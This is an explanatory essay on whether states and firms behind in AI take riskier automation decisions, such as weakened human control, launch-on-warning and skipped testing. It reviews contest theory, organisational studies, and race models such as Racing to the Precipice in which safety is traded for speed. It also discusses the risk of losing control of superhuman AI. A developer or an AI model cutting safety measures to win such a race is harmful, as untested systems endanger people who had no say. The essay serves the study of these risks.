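# Why states and firms lagging in AI may adopt riskier automation

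## What it means to lag, and what makes automation risky

Armies, governments and companies are giving software more tasks in which a mistake can kill people, such as picking out targets, driving cars or warning of a missile attack. Writers on security and AI policy often claim that a state or firm behind its rivals in AI is more likely than the leader to do this recklessly, by loosening human control, keeping its forces ready to act at once, or using systems before testing them properly. If that is true, a leader who pulls further ahead may be making its rival more dangerous. The leader would suffer too, since an accidental missile launch or an AI system that nobody can control harms people on every side.

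The claim has a nuclear version and a broader one. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that risky kinds of automation will look more attractive to a country's leaders the more they fear for their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a race for AI that surpasses human abilities, suggesting that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of the technology if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little experimental support. Players who fell behind in a laboratory race tended to take more unsafe steps, but this result came from an exploratory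 analysis after the hypotheses registered in advance had failed. There is hardly any direct evidence on AI in nuclear forces. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, restated the nuclear version in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) and conceded that it is too early to test it.

### Four ways of being behind

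A laggard is a state or firm that is clearly less capable in a given technology than the rival it compares itself to. The capability gap is the difference between what their systems can do. Discussions of laggards often confuse this gap with weaker conventional (non-nuclear) forces, doubt about one's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (a second strike), or a weak market position. An actor can have any one of these problems without the others.

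Britain trails the United States and China in AI, but it can retaliate with missile submarines that depend little on AI. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia but is strong in drones. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, argues that the war in Ukraine shows armies need AI-enabled weapons where jamming disrupts the link between drone and pilot. China is one of the two leading powers in AI, yet in 2019 Horowitz and colleagues reported fear among its officials that their forces would fail to detect a sudden strike on the country's nuclear weapons. Boeing had decades of experience building airliners, but in 2011 it was losing orders to a more efficient jet from Airbus.

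Each weakness creates demand for a different kind of automation. Generals short of soldiers look for machines that replace people. Leaders who doubt that their missiles would survive an attack look for quicker warning, or for retaliation that goes ahead without them. A firm losing customers wants an earlier release date. Being behind in AI itself may strengthen the wish to automate while leaving the actor with worse software for the job. Such an actor can still automate with hand-written if-then rules, which engineers have used in nuclear and aviation systems for decades and which require no lead in machine learning.

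Horowitz names North Korea and Pakistan as the countries that might be most tempted to automate, because they see their arsenals as vulnerable. He suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers follows from its perceived conventional inferiority to the United States. Neither explanation involves a lag in AI. The nuclear argument therefore applies to insecure states, and to AI laggards only where the lag causes the insecurity, for instance if a rival could use AI to track mobile missile launchers well enough to destroy them. Horowitz thinks this is harder than it sounds, since a launcher can move before the strike arrives.

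Inexperience is also different from lagging. People new to a technology may misjudge its faults whether they are ahead or behind, and the leader often encounters those faults first.

### Control, trigger speed and testing

Automation is riskier when it has less human control, a faster trigger or less testing than the same actor would accept under less pressure. A poor country with cruder systems than its rival has not necessarily chosen riskier automation in this sense; it may have built the best it could afford.

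The usual scale for human control comes from the US military. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention. Outside warfare, the same terms describe whether a person must approve each action, can only veto it, or has no part in it. American policy permits weapons with no human in the loop. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz complains that officials and experts keep citing a stricter requirement that does not exist.

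These labels can overstate how much control people have. A fire-and-forget missile counts as "in the loop" because a person chose the target, even though nobody has to steer it afterwards. In the 2003 Iraq War, crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries had the final say over firing, but they shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted wrong signals from their automated radar. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over better evidence or one's own judgement. A state or firm can lose control this way even if the system's official label stays the same.

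Trigger speed is how much time and evidence an actor requires before it acts. A nuclear power can wait until warheads have landed before it retaliates, or it can launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack. Pre-delegation also saves time, by giving commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons without a new order from the top. Both can still leave the decision to a human, whether a president with minutes to answer an alarm or an officer who already holds the authority. Conventional forces are also under pressure to act faster. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that ships, bases and vehicles already rely on automatic defences against incoming rockets and missiles because people react too slowly. If one side automates more of its operations to act faster, the other may follow to keep up.

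Testing is the easiest of these to count. While developing the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, engineers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard called vortex ring state. The hazard caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

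A U.S. Department of Defense directive now requires autonomous weapons to be proven reliable under realistic conditions and retested if machine learning changes them. Senior officials must approve the weapons it covers before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review for "urgent military need", which is when one would expect a hard-pressed actor to take risks. Under the fiscal 2026 defense act, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year.

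### Automation that lowers the risk

Automation can reduce risk, as it has in airliners and nuclear power plants. In nuclear forces, software that recognised a missile launch sooner could "buy back time", as Horowitz puts it, for leaders to consider whether the alarm is real. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that optimists about nuclear automation argue it could make early warning more accurate and reduce the chance of missing a real attack, which would make a first strike less likely to succeed. Former Soviet officers have said that even Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating after the leadership had been killed, was meant to relieve leaders of the pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning.

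The same automation can make a precaution possible and also defeat it. After the Cold War, the United States reportedly aimed its missiles at the open ocean in peacetime, and Russia removed the targets from its own. Leaders on both sides could accept this because computers could restore the wartime targets in about ten seconds. An American missile launched by accident would then fall into the sea. But Russian missiles reportedly reverted to their wartime targets in the United States if they took off without a flight plan, so removing the targets would not have helped in an accidental launch.

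Refusing to automate can also be dangerous. Horowitz describes a "trust gap", a period in which officers distrust software that already works better than they believe, and so go without its help in spotting false alarms. The risk a laggard has taken therefore depends less on how many tasks it has automated than on whether it accepted weaker control, less time to intervene or less testing when automating them.

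### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and they must never go off by accident or on anyone else's order. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma. Scott Sagan, who studied the safety record of American nuclear forces, thought it effectively impossible to satisfy both demands.

Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, explains why measures that keep nuclear weapons ready for use tend to conflict with measures that prevent inadvertent or unauthorised use. Weapons that can be launched at a moment's notice, or that fire automatically, are more open to inadvertent use. Locking weapons against unauthorised launch and keeping them disconnected from the command network make it more likely that an enemy will destroy or disable them in a crisis. Backup communications and drilled procedures ease this conflict,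 but they cost money and add to the staff's work. More sophisticated command systems also fail in more complicated ways and give hackers more to attack.

Early warning involves the same trade-off. An alarm set to miss as few attacks as possible will raise more false alarms, like the Soviet alert of 1983 that reported five American missiles where there were none. Horowitz and colleagues write that American officials worry more about false alarms, while their Chinese counterparts worry more about missed attacks. This fits how safe each side thinks its arsenal is. A government sure of its second strike can lean towards "never", because it could still retaliate after a missed warning. A government without that assurance has to fear a missed warning more. It may accept a higher chance of accident without being careless, because it judges that danger to be the smaller one.

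### The argument in four premises

The claim that laggards automate more dangerously rests on four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Being behind raises the value of a gamble.
2. Riskier automation offers a real chance to catch up or hold on.
3. The laggard does not bear, or does not weigh, enough of the cost of failure.
4. Nothing else (doctrine, law, leaders' wish for control) stops it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that winning is worth 100 to each competitor. A shortcut carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, but otherwise raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points. A competitor whose shortcut ends in disaster loses 50 and cannot win. If the laggard starts with a 10 per cent chance of winning, caution is worth 10 to it and the shortcut is worth 13 (0.9 × 0.2 × 100, minus an expected loss of 5 from disaster), so it takes the shortcut. If the leader starts with an 80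 per cent chance, caution is worth 80 to it and the shortcut only 76 (0.9 × 0.9 × 100, minus 5), so it holds back. The risk of disaster is the same for both, but the leader has a much larger chance of winning to lose.

Modest changes to these numbers reverse the laggard's choice. If the shortcut adds only 3 points to its chance of winning, the value of the gamble falls to 6.7, below the value of 10 for caution. If a disaster means a loss of 100 instead of 50, the gamble's value falls to 8. A law or an order from senior leaders can also forbid the shortcut, regardless of the calculation.

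The likely gains from riskier automation may not always justify the gamble. Automated retaliation, for example, deters only an enemy who believes in it, and Horowitz and colleagues note that a government cannot easily demonstrate what its software would do. Armed forces are, however, used to accidents. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 US service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and that accidents made up nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in the service. He adds that organisations may distort their own view of the risk, so the premise has to cover harms that people fail to weigh as well as harms that fall on others. Nobody in the V-22 programme, for instance, decided that the aircraft was worth the 30 lives lost during its development. Nuclear war differs from such accidents because those who caused it would be among its victims, and its obvious destructiveness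 makes officers and politicians cautious.

The wish for control may be the biggest obstacle to automation. Horowitz expects armed forces to resist fully automating early warning, even where a government fears an attack on its leadership, because officers want weapons that work and that they command themselves. Autocrats have even more reason to keep the decision to launch in their own hands. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives the example of China, where only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. But a ruler who fears a coup may prefer machines to officers, so the wish for control can also encourage automation.

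### The rival claim about close races

Other writers expect the greatest danger when competitors are nearly level. In a close race a small gain in speed can decide who wins, so everyone has a reason to skip tests, while a competitor far behind may see no hope and stop trying. In the example above, the shortcut would on this view add most to the chance of winning near a tie and very little when the gap is large. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) cites economic models from the 1980s that dealt with leapfrogging and the discouragement of laggards. Its own model concerns AI firms that have agreed to slow down together. The longer a firm's new abilities take to become visible, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more it gains by breaking the agreement. Even a firm that isn't behind can therefore be tempted to break the agreement to get ahead.

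Scharre argued that even without an arms race, armed forces could cut testing if they wanted to field systems before competitors did, or merely believed they were in a race. By one scholarly definition, an arms race requires military spending to grow by more than 10 per cent a year. American defence spending on AI research was about $5 billion in fiscal 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, and he concluded that no such race was under way.

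Even slow bureaucracies can rush a system into production. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from conception to operational deployment, yet the Pentagon put it into production before its first test flight. Both the F-35 and the V-22 came from the world's leading military power, and the pressure Scharre documents in the V-22's case came from a funding deadline, not a rival's aircraft. Leading states can also find automatic retaliation attractive. Lowther and McGiffin, whom *Out of the Loop Again* quotes, suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated strategic response system based on AI.

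A competitor just behind the leader fits both the claim about laggards and the claim about close races, so we can't use such cases to choose between them. Better evidence comes from actors far behind, whether they took the risk or held back, and from leaders who took it despite a comfortable margin.

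## Why a competitor that is behind may prefer a gamble

The idea that a gamble is worth more to a competitor that is behind comes from contest theory, the branch of economics that studies competitions in which rewards depend on rank. If only the winner gets anything, a competitor should care about its average result only as far as it affects the chance of finishing first. A competitor that is well ahead wants predictable results, because it will win unless something unusual happens. One that is well behind needs something unusual to happen, so it gains from variance, the spread of possible results around the average, and may choose a risky option even though the average result is worse.

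### A worked example

Suppose a laggard needs 10 points to catch the leader, who for simplicity stands still. It can install a safe system that yields 6 points for certain, or a risky one that yields 12 points with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The risky system yields only 3.6 points on average, but it gives the laggard a 30% chance of winning, while the safe system gives it none.

With a gap of 3 points, the safe system becomes the better choice because it wins every time, while the risky one wins only three times in ten. With a gap of 20, neither system can win, so the laggard has no reason to gamble and may as well play safe or give up. Given these two systems, gambling makes sense only if the gap is more than 6 points and no more than 12.

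So far, a laggard whose gamble failed lost only the race. Now suppose that winning is worth V and that the laggard suffers a loss L whenever the risky system fails, for instance through a fatal accident.

| Gap to the leader | Value of the safe system | Value of the risky system | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | V | 0.3V − 0.7L | Safe |
| 10 points | 0 | 0.3V − 0.7L | Risky if 0.3V exceeds 0.7L |
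| 20 points | 0 | −0.7L | Safe, or give up |

At a gap of 10, caution is worth 0, so the gamble is the better choice when 0.3V exceeds 0.7L, or when the loss (L) is less than about 43 per cent of the prize (V). If V is 100 and L is 30, the gamble is worth 9 (30 minus 21). If L is 50, the gamble is worth −5, and the laggard does better to accept defeat.

### Formal models of the gamble

*R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) models the sporting intuition that a laggard has nothing to lose. In each period of an endless race, players choose between a steady technology and an erratic one. Under certain conditions, the leader's best response to the laggard is to pick the steady technology, and the laggard's best response is to pick the erratic one. *Go For Broke or Play It Safe?*, by Cabral and Anderson, reaches a similar result for players who can change the variance of their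 progress but not its average. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

In those models the laggard need not accept a worse result on average, but in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral 2000) it does. Two firms with fixed research budgets choose between two research paths, one slightly more promising than the other. If both take the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. The laggard therefore wants to take a different path from the leader, while the leader wants to take the same one. The laggard ends up on the less promising path more than half the time, and on average it falls further behind. If laggards reason this way, we should expect most of their gambles to fail.

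The result applies only when the two paths have nearly equal odds of success. If one is much better, both firms take it. It also requires exactly two competitors. Cabral compares the situation to sailing, where the leader in a two-boat race can copy the moves of the boat behind, but the best tactics in a larger fleet are much harder to work out. AI has several serious competitors, so a firm in third place can't tell as easily which rival it needs to differ from.

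None of these laggards can quit, but *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which they can. Competitors pay a constant cost to stay in the race, and only the one in front can win at any given moment. A safe action moves a competitor forward at a steady rate of 1, while a risky action moves it forward at an average rate of 1 + π, with random swings of size σ. The follower always takes the risky action, however low π is, until the gap reaches a threshold, and then it drops out. This matches the worked example's switch from gambling at a gap of 10 to giving up at 20. The threshold rises with the size of the prize relative to the cost of competing, so a more valuable prize keeps a laggard gambling for longer.

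In Liu's model, the leader sometimes gambles too. If the risky move is no better on average than the safe one, the leader never takes it. If it is moderately better, the leader takes it when the follower is close to quitting, to push it out. If it is much better, both competitors take it throughout. The follower's willingness to take terrible gambles also depends on the assumption that a competitor whose gamble fails loses ground and time but faces no equivalent of L. That assumption matters a great deal for weapons or AI.

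### Leaders who gamble for resurrection

The people who make decisions for a state or firm may have more to gain from a gamble, or less to lose, than the organisation they run. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treated foreign military intervention as a principal-agent problem, in which a head of state acts on behalf of citizens who usually know much less about the intervention than he does and cannot fully check what he is doing. A leader "gambles for resurrection" when he expects to lose office over a failing war and so fights on or escalates, hoping that a late success will save him.

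In the worked example, suppose the gap is 10, the prize is 100, and the country would lose 50 if the gamble failed. The country should be cautious. But its leader will lose office whether the defeat is ordinary or disastrous, so his own L is close to zero, and almost any prize makes the gamble worthwhile for him. A chief executive whose board will dismiss him if a product is late faces a similar choice.

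This motive depends on how secure a political leader is in office, which may have little to do with the country's rank in technology. The head of a leading AI power could gamble to survive a scandal or a lost war, while a secure ruler of a lagging country might see no need to gamble.

### Losses, aspirations and threats

Psychologists have offered reasons to expect gambling even without a winner-takes-all prize. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they face a loss. Someone facing a certain loss of £500 may prefer an even chance of losing £1,000 or nothing, although the average loss is the same. On this theory, a country just overtaken by a rival would be more inclined to gamble than one that has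 trailed for decades and regards its position as normal.

In 1963, Richard Cyert and James March made a related argument about companies. Managers compare results with an aspiration level based on the firm's past performance or that of similar firms. When results fall short, they look for remedies and accept more risk. March and Zur Shapira later added a second reference point, the level of performance at which the organisation would fail. As results get worse, managers take more risk if they focus on the aspiration level and less if they focus on survival. Boyle and Shapira, in *The liability of leading*, found a somewhat similar split among champions on the American quiz show Jeopardy!. Leaders focused on their aspirations, while those behind shifted their attention between aspiration and survival.

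The threat-rigidity thesis predicts caution, or at least habit, whereas the other theories predict a gamble. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that people, groups and organisations under threat take in less information and fall back on their best-learned response, and that decisions are left to fewer, more senior people. They based this on earlier research, including experiments on stress, and collected no new data. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found that researchers still needed to clarify which threats make organisations rigid and under what conditions.

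Rigidity can reduce some risks and increase others. A threatened army that moves decisions up to its top commanders is less likely to pre-delegate the use of nuclear weapons. But if its best-drilled routine is to launch on warning, falling back on that routine will make an accident more likely.

Audia and Greve (2006), in *Less Likely to Fail*, tested the two predictions on 11 listed Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995 (178 firm-years). They measured risk by factory expansion, because a shipyard cannot easily sell its specialised machinery if orders stop. When return on equity fell below the firm's recent record, small shipbuilders cut back and large ones expanded. They estimated that a further shortfall of 10 percentage points was associated with about 7 per cent less machinery at the smallest firm, which had 538 employees, and about 30 per cent more at the largest, Mitsubishi, which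 had 78,104. On some other measures, the large firms did not react.

Audia and Greve's explanation is that small firms see poor results as a threat of bankruptcy, while large firms can afford a failed investment. The pattern held after they controlled for cash flow, so a simple shortage of money does not seem to explain it. If the pattern holds more widely, the most dangerous laggard may be a large, well-funded one that has lost ground, while a small one may be too worried about survival to gamble.

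The shipbuilders also did not react to doing worse than their competitors, only to doing worse than they had before. This counts against the claim about AI laggards, which is about the distance to a rival. The result may be specific to shipbuilding, though, because yards differ so much that managers might not find them comparable. Greve had earlier found that radio stations responded strongly to comparison with their peers. Because results in this literature vary, *Organizational responses to performance feedback* (2021) pooled 113 studies to find out which conditions shape a firm's response.

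### Fund managers who trail at mid-year

*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that new money tends to flow to the mutual funds with the best returns in a calendar year, and that the reward rises steeply near the top of the rankings. A manager who trails in June therefore has a reason to take more risk in the second half of the year.

In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied the records of 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were losing at mid-year tended to raise their volatility (the size of the swings in their returns) more than winning funds did. For a while, this was the standard real-world evidence that competitors gamble when they are behind.

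Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, then repeated the comparison with daily returns, which give a much more precise estimate of volatility than a handful of monthly returns. The difference between losers and winners disappeared. Busse traced the earlier result to a bias in the monthly estimates caused by correlation between a fund's returns on consecutive days. Theoretical predictions also vary. *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* models fund managers who cannot bet on falling prices, and finds that the mid-year winners choose the more volatile portfolios. Mutual funds are therefore weak evidence that laggards take more risk.

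### Weightlifters and racing drivers

Weightlifting gives a better measure of risk, because each athlete must announce a weight before trying to lift it. A heavier weight scores more if the lift succeeds, but a failed attempt scores nothing. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses 41,550 observations of 3,763 lifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. It compares the same athlete at different ranks within one competition, to avoid mistaking differences in ability for an effect of rank, since better lifters both rank higher and choose heavier weights.

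Lifters took more risk as they dropped from first place to sixth, then less as they dropped further. In seventeenth place they took about as much risk as in first. Lifters in sixth place announced a weight about 1.8 kilograms heavier than when leading, which is roughly half the usual increase between attempts. That estimate corrects for the effect of earlier lifts on both rank and the next choice of weight. Simpler estimates also show a peak at sixth place, but the difference is only 0.65 to 0.89 kilograms.

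The pattern fits the idea that lifters respond to prizes. The largest differences in risk between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth, the cutoff for a medal. Lifters also announced 1.2 kilograms more when the rival above was close and the one below was far away, and 1.2 kilograms less when the rival above was far away and the one below was close. They also took more risk in tightly packed fields, which supports the competing claim that close races are dangerous.

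These gambles are small. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about one percentage point, so even the larger estimate implies about two more failures in every hundred attempts. For the same weight, an athlete was at least 10 per cent more likely to succeed in sixth place than in first, and Genakos and Pagliero suspect that pressure at the top was the cause.

Crashes in motor racing suggest that competitors take more risks when they fear being overtaken. *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) studied the top American stock-car series from 1990 to 2003. Drivers crashed more often when several rivals just below them in the standings threatened to overtake them. This mattered more than having rivals within reach above, and it mattered most when the rankings had become fairly stable. A driver can face this pressure in second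 place or in tenth, so lagging alone does not explain the crashes. Greve's account of a 2018 paper by Piezunka and colleagues describes a similar pattern in Formula One, where drivers of similar age collided especially often if they also had similar status.

Other evidence is even less favourable. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* looked at professional teams that began the second stage of a contest ahead or behind, and found no support for the expected "nothing to lose" behaviour. In the laboratory experiment reported in *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) set up tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 per cent of the players chose that strategy in the first rounds. Players took significantly less risk when the experimenters reduced the number of contestants or stopped showing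 them what the winners had done. Competition can evidently lead people to take bad gambles even when being behind gives them no good reason to.

### From sport to states and firms

In Cambridge Judge Business School's *The 'choke factor'* (2017), Genakos describes tournaments as having rewards that are fixed in advance, concentrated at the top and dependent on relative performance. Competition in AI has these features only in part. Nobody has fixed the prize, and a company with the second-best model can still sell it. If a respectable second place is worth 10 and a failed gamble would forfeit it, caution is a better choice than the gamble worth 9 in the worked example. Nuclear deterrence is even less like a tournament, since a country needs enough weapons to survive an attack but doesn't need the most. The contest argument fits best where a laggard believes that its rival's lead will be decisive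 and permanent, as some officials might in a race for AI that surpasses human abilities.

Unlike a weightlifter, who can see every rival's score, states and firms have to guess at secret programmes, and a wrong guess can lead to a gamble that the true gap would not justify. Suppose a laggard gambles because it believes it trails by 10 points. If it actually trails by 3, it gives up a certain win. If it trails by 20, it takes the risk for nothing, because even a successful gamble would leave it behind. Secrecy makes the perceived gap matter more than the real one, but it does not always favour gambling, because errors can also make a laggard too cautious.

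Contest theory also does not settle what kind of risk a laggard will take. In Cabral's models, the risk is that research fails, which harms nobody else. Cabral (1994), in *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios*, even argued that market competition leads firms to take less research risk than would be best for society. An AI company can take this kind of risk by betting on an unusual design, without loosening human control or skipping tests. Skipping tests is a different kind of gamble, and the time it saves is useful to a leader as well. If the saving is large enough, Liu's result for highly rewarding risky moves suggests that both competitors would skip tests.

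The biggest difference is that an untested weapon or AI system can harm people who had no say in the decision, while a lifter who fails loses only his own attempt. In the worked example, with a gap of 10, a prize of 100 and a loss of 50, the laggard should hold back because its expected loss (0.7L) is 35 and its expected prize is only 30. If half the loss falls on others and the laggard ignores their share, the expected loss it counts drops to 17.5 and it gambles. An accidental nuclear war, by contrast, would harm the laggard too.

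## Models and an experiment on races for risky technology

Some economists and political scientists have built race models in which one competitor's failure is a disaster for everyone. They disagree about whether the leader or the laggard is more dangerous, largely because they differ on who gets to deploy the technology and on whether an accident is more likely with the most advanced system or with the one its owner understands least.

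### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the team's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

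A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's does, while a disaster gives every team 0. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because its own AI might fail. Conceding is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI might fail too. The runner-up therefore has a reason to cut corners whenever

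s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

The leader anticipates this and sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level that doesn't tempt the runner-up to overtake. If the gap is at least as large as e, the leader can be fully safe. With enmity at 0.8, a gap of 0.8 allows full safety. The leader's safety falls to 0.5 with a gap of 0.4, and to 0.125 with a gap of 0.1, which means an 87.5 per cent chance of disaster.

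The runner-up chooses even less safety than the leader. At a gap of 0.4, it picks 0.1 (0.5 minus the gap). But only the winner builds an AI, so the runner-up's recklessness does harm only by pressuring the leader to cut its own safety. The model therefore supports the claim that close races are the dangerous ones, because a laggard far behind doesn't put that pressure on the leader.

### What rivals know about each other

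More information can make this race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give zero risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, a risk of about 8 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 23 per cent if each team knows both.

A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak. Since the stronger team wins, the winner will have cut safety only if both teams are weak. Teams that know each other's capabilities cut safety when they are closely matched, even if both are strong. This knowledge can therefore make the race riskier, but the reverse can be true when enmity is low and capability matters less. For example, with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is about 42 per cent if both teams know both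 capabilities and 56 per cent if each knows only its own.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the warning about information depends on how much luck the race involves. In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues gave the lower scorer a chance, so that a state with a performance lead of d wins with probability

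1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50.

When luck mostly decides the result, a state gains very little by giving up safety for slightly more speed. Rivals who can see each other's progress may also discover that they are far apart, and then compete less. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. Below that, in less decisive races, secrecy is more dangerous because a weak state may gamble without knowing how far behind it is.

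Their main historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, compared with its own 40. Argentina and Brazil could see how far they were behind the nuclear powers, and chose not to race although they had the technical ability to build a bomb. North Korea went ahead anyway because its enmity was high enough.

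Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it. The cases also give more evidence about how fast countries built weapons than about whether engineers skipped safety work. In the missile race, the country that hurried was ahead but thought it was behind. Similarly, fear of a German bomb helped keep the American atomic bomb project going, though Germany never built one. The project continued even though some of its physicists worried from 1942 that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later calculations made this look very unlikely, but the worry lasted until the first test in 1945.

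The race becomes even more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by running risky tests during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that both sides then choose less safety, because each side's caution protects it from only part of the danger.

### A laggard that can deploy

The losing team in *Racing to the Precipice* never gets to use its technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper on races between states, models a laggard that can deploy whatever technology it has and may do so before understanding it well enough to use it safely.

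Each side has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. Each round, it chooses how capable a version to deploy, from 0 (nothing yet) up to its knowledge level. At the end of the round, it has a fixed chance, α, of moving up a level. A side that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology, so its version works every time and cannot cause a disaster.

Below level 3, a deployment can lead to a win, a disaster or a harmless failure that lets the race continue. The chance of disaster is δ0 (the full risk) if a side deploys the most capable version it can build, and falls to δ1 (the partial risk) if it deploys a version one level lower. The chance of a harmless failure depends on the version's capability and is lower for the stronger version (σ2) than for the weaker one (σ1).

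One of the paper's examples sets δ0 at 0.11, δ1 at 0.01 and σ2 at 0.75. These numbers leave only a narrow range for σ1, and the table uses 0.86.

| Knowledge | Capability deployed | Disaster | Harmless failure | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 86% | 13% |
| 2 | 2 | 11% | 75% | 14% |

If both sides deploy in the same round, the side with the more capable version goes first, or a coin toss decides if the versions are equally capable. The other side gets its turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly.

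In Stafford and colleagues' model, a side gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and both sides get −1 if there is a disaster. They assume that e is less than 1, so each side would rather lose than suffer the disaster. Their model doesn't cover a country that would rather see both sides destroyed than lose.

### The laggard's last chance

Stafford and colleagues work out the best strategies for the whole race. The laggard's basic choice is easier to follow in a simplified version, in which it has one chance to deploy and the leader wins if it doesn't succeed. Waiting is then worth −e. If the laggard deploys, it suffers a disaster with probability δ0 and loses to the leader after a harmless failure with probability σ1, so deploying is worth −δ0 − σ1e. Deploying is the better choice when

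−δ0 − σ1e > −e, which is the same as e(1 − σ1) > δ0.

In the table's first row, 1 − σ1 is 0.14 and δ0 is 0.11. At an enmity of 0.6, the left side is 0.084, which is below δ0, so the laggard waits. At an enmity of 0.9, it is 0.126, which is above δ0, so the laggard deploys and accepts an 11 per cent chance of disaster for a 3 per cent chance of winning.

At an enmity of 0.9, this risk is worth taking because losing is almost as bad as disaster. A disaster would leave the laggard only 0.1 worse off than losing, so an 11 per cent chance of one lowers its expected payoff by 0.011. A win would leave it 0.9 better off than losing, so a 3 per cent chance of one raises its expected payoff by 0.027. If the laggard had first caught up to level 2, it could have deployed a version of the same capability with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a 13 per cent chance of winning.

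Dividing both sides of the rule by 1 − σ1 gives e > δ0/(1 − σ1), where the right side is the share of race-ending attempts that end in disaster. In the example that share is 11 out of 14, so the laggard gambles only if its enmity is above about 0.79. Few governments would consider a rival's lead in AI 79 per cent as bad as a nuclear war. But if the laggard's technology had a 45 per cent chance of winning and a 5 per cent chance of disaster, an enmity just above 0.1 would be enough. A laggard is more likely to gamble if its existing technology might work, or if the disaster it risks isn't much worse than losing.

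The simplified rule leaves out two parts of the full model that have opposite effects. The laggard might catch up later, which makes waiting more attractive. But the leader might cause a disaster in the meantime, which gives the laggard a reason to end the race sooner. Leaders can reason the same way about a reckless laggard, so a laggard's risk-taking may also make the leader take more risk.

### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie
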